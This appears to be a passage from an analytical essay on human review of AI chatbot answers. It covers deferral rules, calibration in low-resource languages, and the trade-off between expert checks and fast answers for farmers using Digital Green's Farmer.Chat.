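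Chow's rule is a special case of the formula for V. If the reviewer is perfect (c = 1 and s = 0) and the loss from a wrong answer is 1, a check is worthwhile whenever p is greater than D + T. This sum is Chow's threshold, t.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule gives the best trade-off only when the machine's probability estimates are accurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A chatbot could similarly have a separate threshold for each language.

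### Learning to defer

Chow's rule gives every rejection the same penalty, even if the person who receives the question is likely to get it wrong. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, take the expert's mistakes into account. Their method counts the model's errors when the model answers, and the expert's errors when it defers (passes the case to the expert). The best policy is to defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. If there is also a penalty for asking the expert, the expert's chance of being right must exceed the model's by at least that penalty.

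Suppose a model is 70% likely to be right about when to take iron tablets, and a nurse-midwife is 60% likely. Chow's rule with a rejection cost of 0.2 would pass the question to her, while Mozannar and Sontag's rule would let the model answer. In practice, one of ASHABot's supervisors got this same question wrong when the chatbot got it right.

Mozannar and Sontag train the model and the rule for deferring to the expert together, so the model can concentrate on cases where the expert is weak. In their example, the cases fall into two groups, the expert is perfect on the larger one, and the model can only separate answers with a straight line. If the model is trained alone, it tries to fit both groups and does badly on each. Joint training lets it leave the larger group to the expert and learn the smaller one properly.

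Their method gives the model an extra possible output, "defer". The model learns when to defer by training on examples that include both the right answer and the expert's answer. They tested it on images, offensive language and chest X-rays, where each case has one of a few fixed labels. Health advice is harder because two differently worded answers can both be right. Most chatbots' records also contain only the verdicts of experts who had already seen the model's draft. A hospital that hides the draft from the expert for one question in 20, as suggested earlier, would gradually collect the independent answers this training needs.

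The more recent *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns which expert should handle a case and what extra information to give her, accounting for the resources each uses. This could have helped the nurse-midwife who left a question about walking unanswered because she didn't know whether the pregnancy was high-risk. She may have needed only that fact, and supplying it would have taken less expert time than asking two more nurses.

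### Does a model know when it is likely to be wrong?

All these rules need an estimate of how likely the model is to be wrong. To get one, the software can use the probabilities the model assigns to its words, ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree, or ask the model to grade its answer or state its confidence. The estimate is well calibrated if, for example, answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

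The evidence on calibration is discouraging for low-resource languages. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) reviews studies from 2021 to 2024, which found that language models have some ability to judge their own answers but that this ability doesn't carry over reliably from one task to another. Ahuja and colleagues (2022) found worse calibration in low-resource languages and in languages very different from English. Yang and colleagues (2024) also found models generally less well calibrated outside English, although training with examples in several languages partly corrected this.

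Those studies tested models that are now old, and newer ones may be better. But a service shouldn't assume that they are, because underserved users would bear the consequences if it were wrong. Suppose that answers with 85% confidence are right 85% of the time in English but only 60% of the time in Kannada. A service that sends experts only the answers below 80% confidence would release all of these unchecked. Kannada speakers would then get wrong answers 40% of the time, compared with 15% for English speakers, and no expert would catch the errors.

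A team can check whether the model's confidence is useful in each language by having people grade answers at several confidence levels. If high-confidence Kannada answers are right more often than low-confidence ones, a higher threshold for Kannada may solve the problem. If both are right equally often, no threshold will help, and the team needs a different flag, such as the subject of the question or a mismatch between the answer and the retrieved passage.

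### Farmer.Chat

Lakshmi Devi in Bihar now consults an assistant called Farmer.Chat (also written FarmerChat) about her fields. Digital Green, a non-profit, built the assistant and reports in *Cultivating the Future* (2026) that it had more than a million users in five countries by February 2026. Experts check the source material beforehand and some of the conversations afterwards, so no farmer waits for them.

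At first, many farmers had another safeguard in extension agents, the advisers who visit farms. Loukides (2024), in *Generative AI for Farming*, explains that Digital Green designed the tool for these agents and that farmers increasingly used it directly. The Rockefeller Foundation says the first rollout in India went through more than 5,000 government agents. An agent knows or can ask whether a local "bag of rice" weighs 5 kilos or 10, a check that farmers lose when they use the chatbot alone.

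*Farmer.Chat* (Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot with a knowledge base built from expert-vetted sources, including training manuals, research papers, videos and a list of banned products. The chatbot took nine seconds on average to reply and answered about 75% of questions. Gaps in the knowledge base caused two-thirds of the failures, and an expert can fill each gap once for everyone.

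Even with vetted sources, about one answer in ten scored low for faithfulness when a language model compared it with the retrieved passages. One answer to a question about late blight in coffee was entirely about bacterial blight. Low scores would help experts identify answers to check. Experts also have to vet the sources repeatedly, because pesticide approvals and pests' resistance can change within one to three years.

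In 2024, Digital Green also reviewed 15% of its usage logs by hand, according to Loukides. The chatbot had handled about 300,000 questions in a year, so this would have meant 45,000 reviews, or 250 hours at 20 seconds each. Kenyan users asked about 26 questions each in roughly the first year. If a million users asked as many, reviewing 15% would mean nearly 4 million reviews and more than 21,000 hours. But the percentage doesn't need to stay fixed, because a random sample of 1,000 answers estimates the error rate about as well for 26 million questions as for 300,000, although each language and each risky subject needs its own sample.

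Digital Green has since become more selective about what experts review. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (Singh, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a queue that prioritizes common questions, new or ambiguous questions, and answers that have low model confidence or were flagged by earlier reviewers. About 20% of question types account for 70% of the volume, so a single correction can help many farmers.

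Four agricultural experts review the answers. Two of them independently score 20% of the answers, and another 10% of the queue is answers that have been scored before, which shows whether standards are drifting. Repeated answers can't reveal new kinds of error, and a confident answer to a fairly ordinary question may never reach the front of the queue, so the experts should also read some new answers chosen at random.

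After training on the corrected answers, GPT-4o Mini included 50% of the facts that experts thought an answer should contain, up from 26%, but the share of its own statements that matched the experts' facts fell from 64% to 53%. Singh, Ganesh and colleagues accept this trade-off because they consider a missing precaution or dose more dangerous than a slightly imprecise recommendation. That is reasonable for sowing advice, but for pesticides an added statement can be dangerous too. On 200 pesticide questions, their system contradicted the experts about three times, compared with six for the untrained models. This is promising, but the numbers are too small to show that the system is safer.

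They say the main bottleneck is the experts' work of preparing facts. They acknowledge that only field trials can show whether better scores help farmers.

### Waiting as protection

Farmer.Chat gives farmers fast answers that no expert has read. One could object that this puts the risk on farmers, who can't judge the answers or recover from bad ones, and that an expert could catch the errors if the farmers waited.

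Farmers can judge some of the AI's answers themselves. Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues found that some Kenyan users tried the advice on a small part of their land before they trusted it. This works for fertiliser, but a farmer with only one cow can't try a treatment on part of her herd first.

The claim that poorer users have more trouble recovering from mistakes is stronger. 60 Decibels' *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025) surveyed 450 Kenyan users by phone. Their median farm was one acre, and seven in ten said they had applied the chatbot's advice in the past month. If one of them sprays ten times the right dose of pesticide, she may lose much of her season's income and is unlikely to get compensation, so H in the formula is larger for her than for a rich farmer who makes the same mistake.

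Making a user wait protects her only if the expert catches the error and replies in time. Reviewers in several experiments missed many errors, and ASHABot's supervisors took an average of 59 hours to send the few answers they agreed on. A farmer whose maize is infested with caterpillars may spray something before an answer that slow arrives.

### Waiting as rationing

The argument against compulsory checks also starts from the farmer's lack of other advisers. If she would otherwise get no advice, and an unchecked answer is better than none, then compulsory checks deny help to the people they are meant to protect whenever there are too few experts.

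Farming advice is scarce in India. *An Agronomist in Every Pocket* (Pethe, 2026) reports that government agents reach only about 10% of the country's farm households. In the main season of 2019, about 42% of farm households got technical advice from any source. Some of those who got advice relied on dealers who earn money from the products they recommend.

But chatbot users may be better off than these averages suggest. In Kenya, 87% of those surveyed said they couldn't easily find a good alternative to Farmer.Chat. Yet 51% had been to a university or polytechnic, a third named extension workers among their trusted sources, and a quarter named dealers, so people who lacked a good alternative may still have had somewhere else to ask. One Kenyan farmer asked Farmer.Chat about her cow's lumpy skin disease and was pleased to save the vet's fee. For her, the chatbot replaced an expert, and a wrong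 answer could have left her worse off than no reply.

Some evidence suggests that remote advice is better than none. *The impact of digital agricultural extension service* (Cole, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised rollout of a digital service among 13,675 rice farmers in eastern India. Farmers with access knew more, followed more of the recommended practices and had modestly higher yields. Withholding good advice therefore leaves farmers worse off, but the trial doesn't show that unchecked answers from a language model would do as well. A randomised trial of Farmer.Chat in 600 Kenyan villages should be more informative. It will measure knowledge, farming practices, yields and income, according to its AEA RCT Registry entry, *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*, but no results are out yet.

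The benefit of a fast answer depends partly on whether the user can act on it. Pethe imagines a Kenyan farmer who learns from a chatbot that her maize has fall armyworm but can't afford the spray it recommends, so even a correct answer may be of little use to her.

### The facts that decide

In the earlier example, if the service sends all 1,000 answers unchecked, 950 people get a right answer and 50 get a wrong one. If experts check 200 answers chosen at random, which is all they have time for, and the service sends only those, about 196 people get a right answer, 4 get a wrong one and 800 get nothing. Compulsory checking therefore prevents about 46 wrong answers but withholds about 754 right ones. It is better overall only if a wrong answer does more than 16 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

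That seems unlikely for sowing dates, but it is quite possible for a child's medicine. The ratio also changes if the 800 people can get help elsewhere. If most of them would see a nurse the same day, a right answer from the chatbot adds little, and a wrong one may stop them from seeing her.

| What to find out | Supports waiting for a check | Supports answering at once |
|---|---|---|
| What would the user do without an answer? | See a competent person in time | Do nothing, or follow worse advice |
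| How often is the model wrong in this language and on this subject? | Often, or nobody has measured it | Rarely |
| Can the user undo the harm? | No, as with an overdose | Yes, as with a trial on a small plot |
| When does the check arrive? | Before the user has to act | After the user has had to act |
| What share of errors do reviewers catch? | Most of them | Few of them |
| Do enough experts have time? | Yes | No, so some users would get nothing |

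A service can collect most of these facts cheaply. It can phone 200 users whose questions it failed to answer and ask what they did next. It can also let users choose between an unchecked answer now and a checked one later, as long as it is honest about how long they will wait. Users know best how a delay would affect them, although they may not know how dangerous a wrong answer could be.

On present evidence, Digital Green is right to answer most farming questions at once. Advice on pesticide doses and animal medicines needs more safeguards, but farmers can still get it without waiting if the chatbot gives only wording that an expert has approved for that product and crop. If there is no approved wording, the chatbot should tell the farmer so and refer them to a person. Digital Green also plans to let the chatbot help farmers buy what it recommends. An expert's correction would then often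 come too late, so the recommendation would need to be checked before the purchase.

Even if unchecked answers do more good than harm, it seems unfair to give poorer people a chatbot and call that good enough when richer people can see a vet or an agronomist. This unfairness is a good reason for governments to keep hiring extension agents, but not for withholding the chatbot from a farmer who has nothing else today, since that wouldn't bring her an agronomist. If the number of agents falls where the chatbot spreads, farmers who once had a person to ask may be left with only the chatbot.
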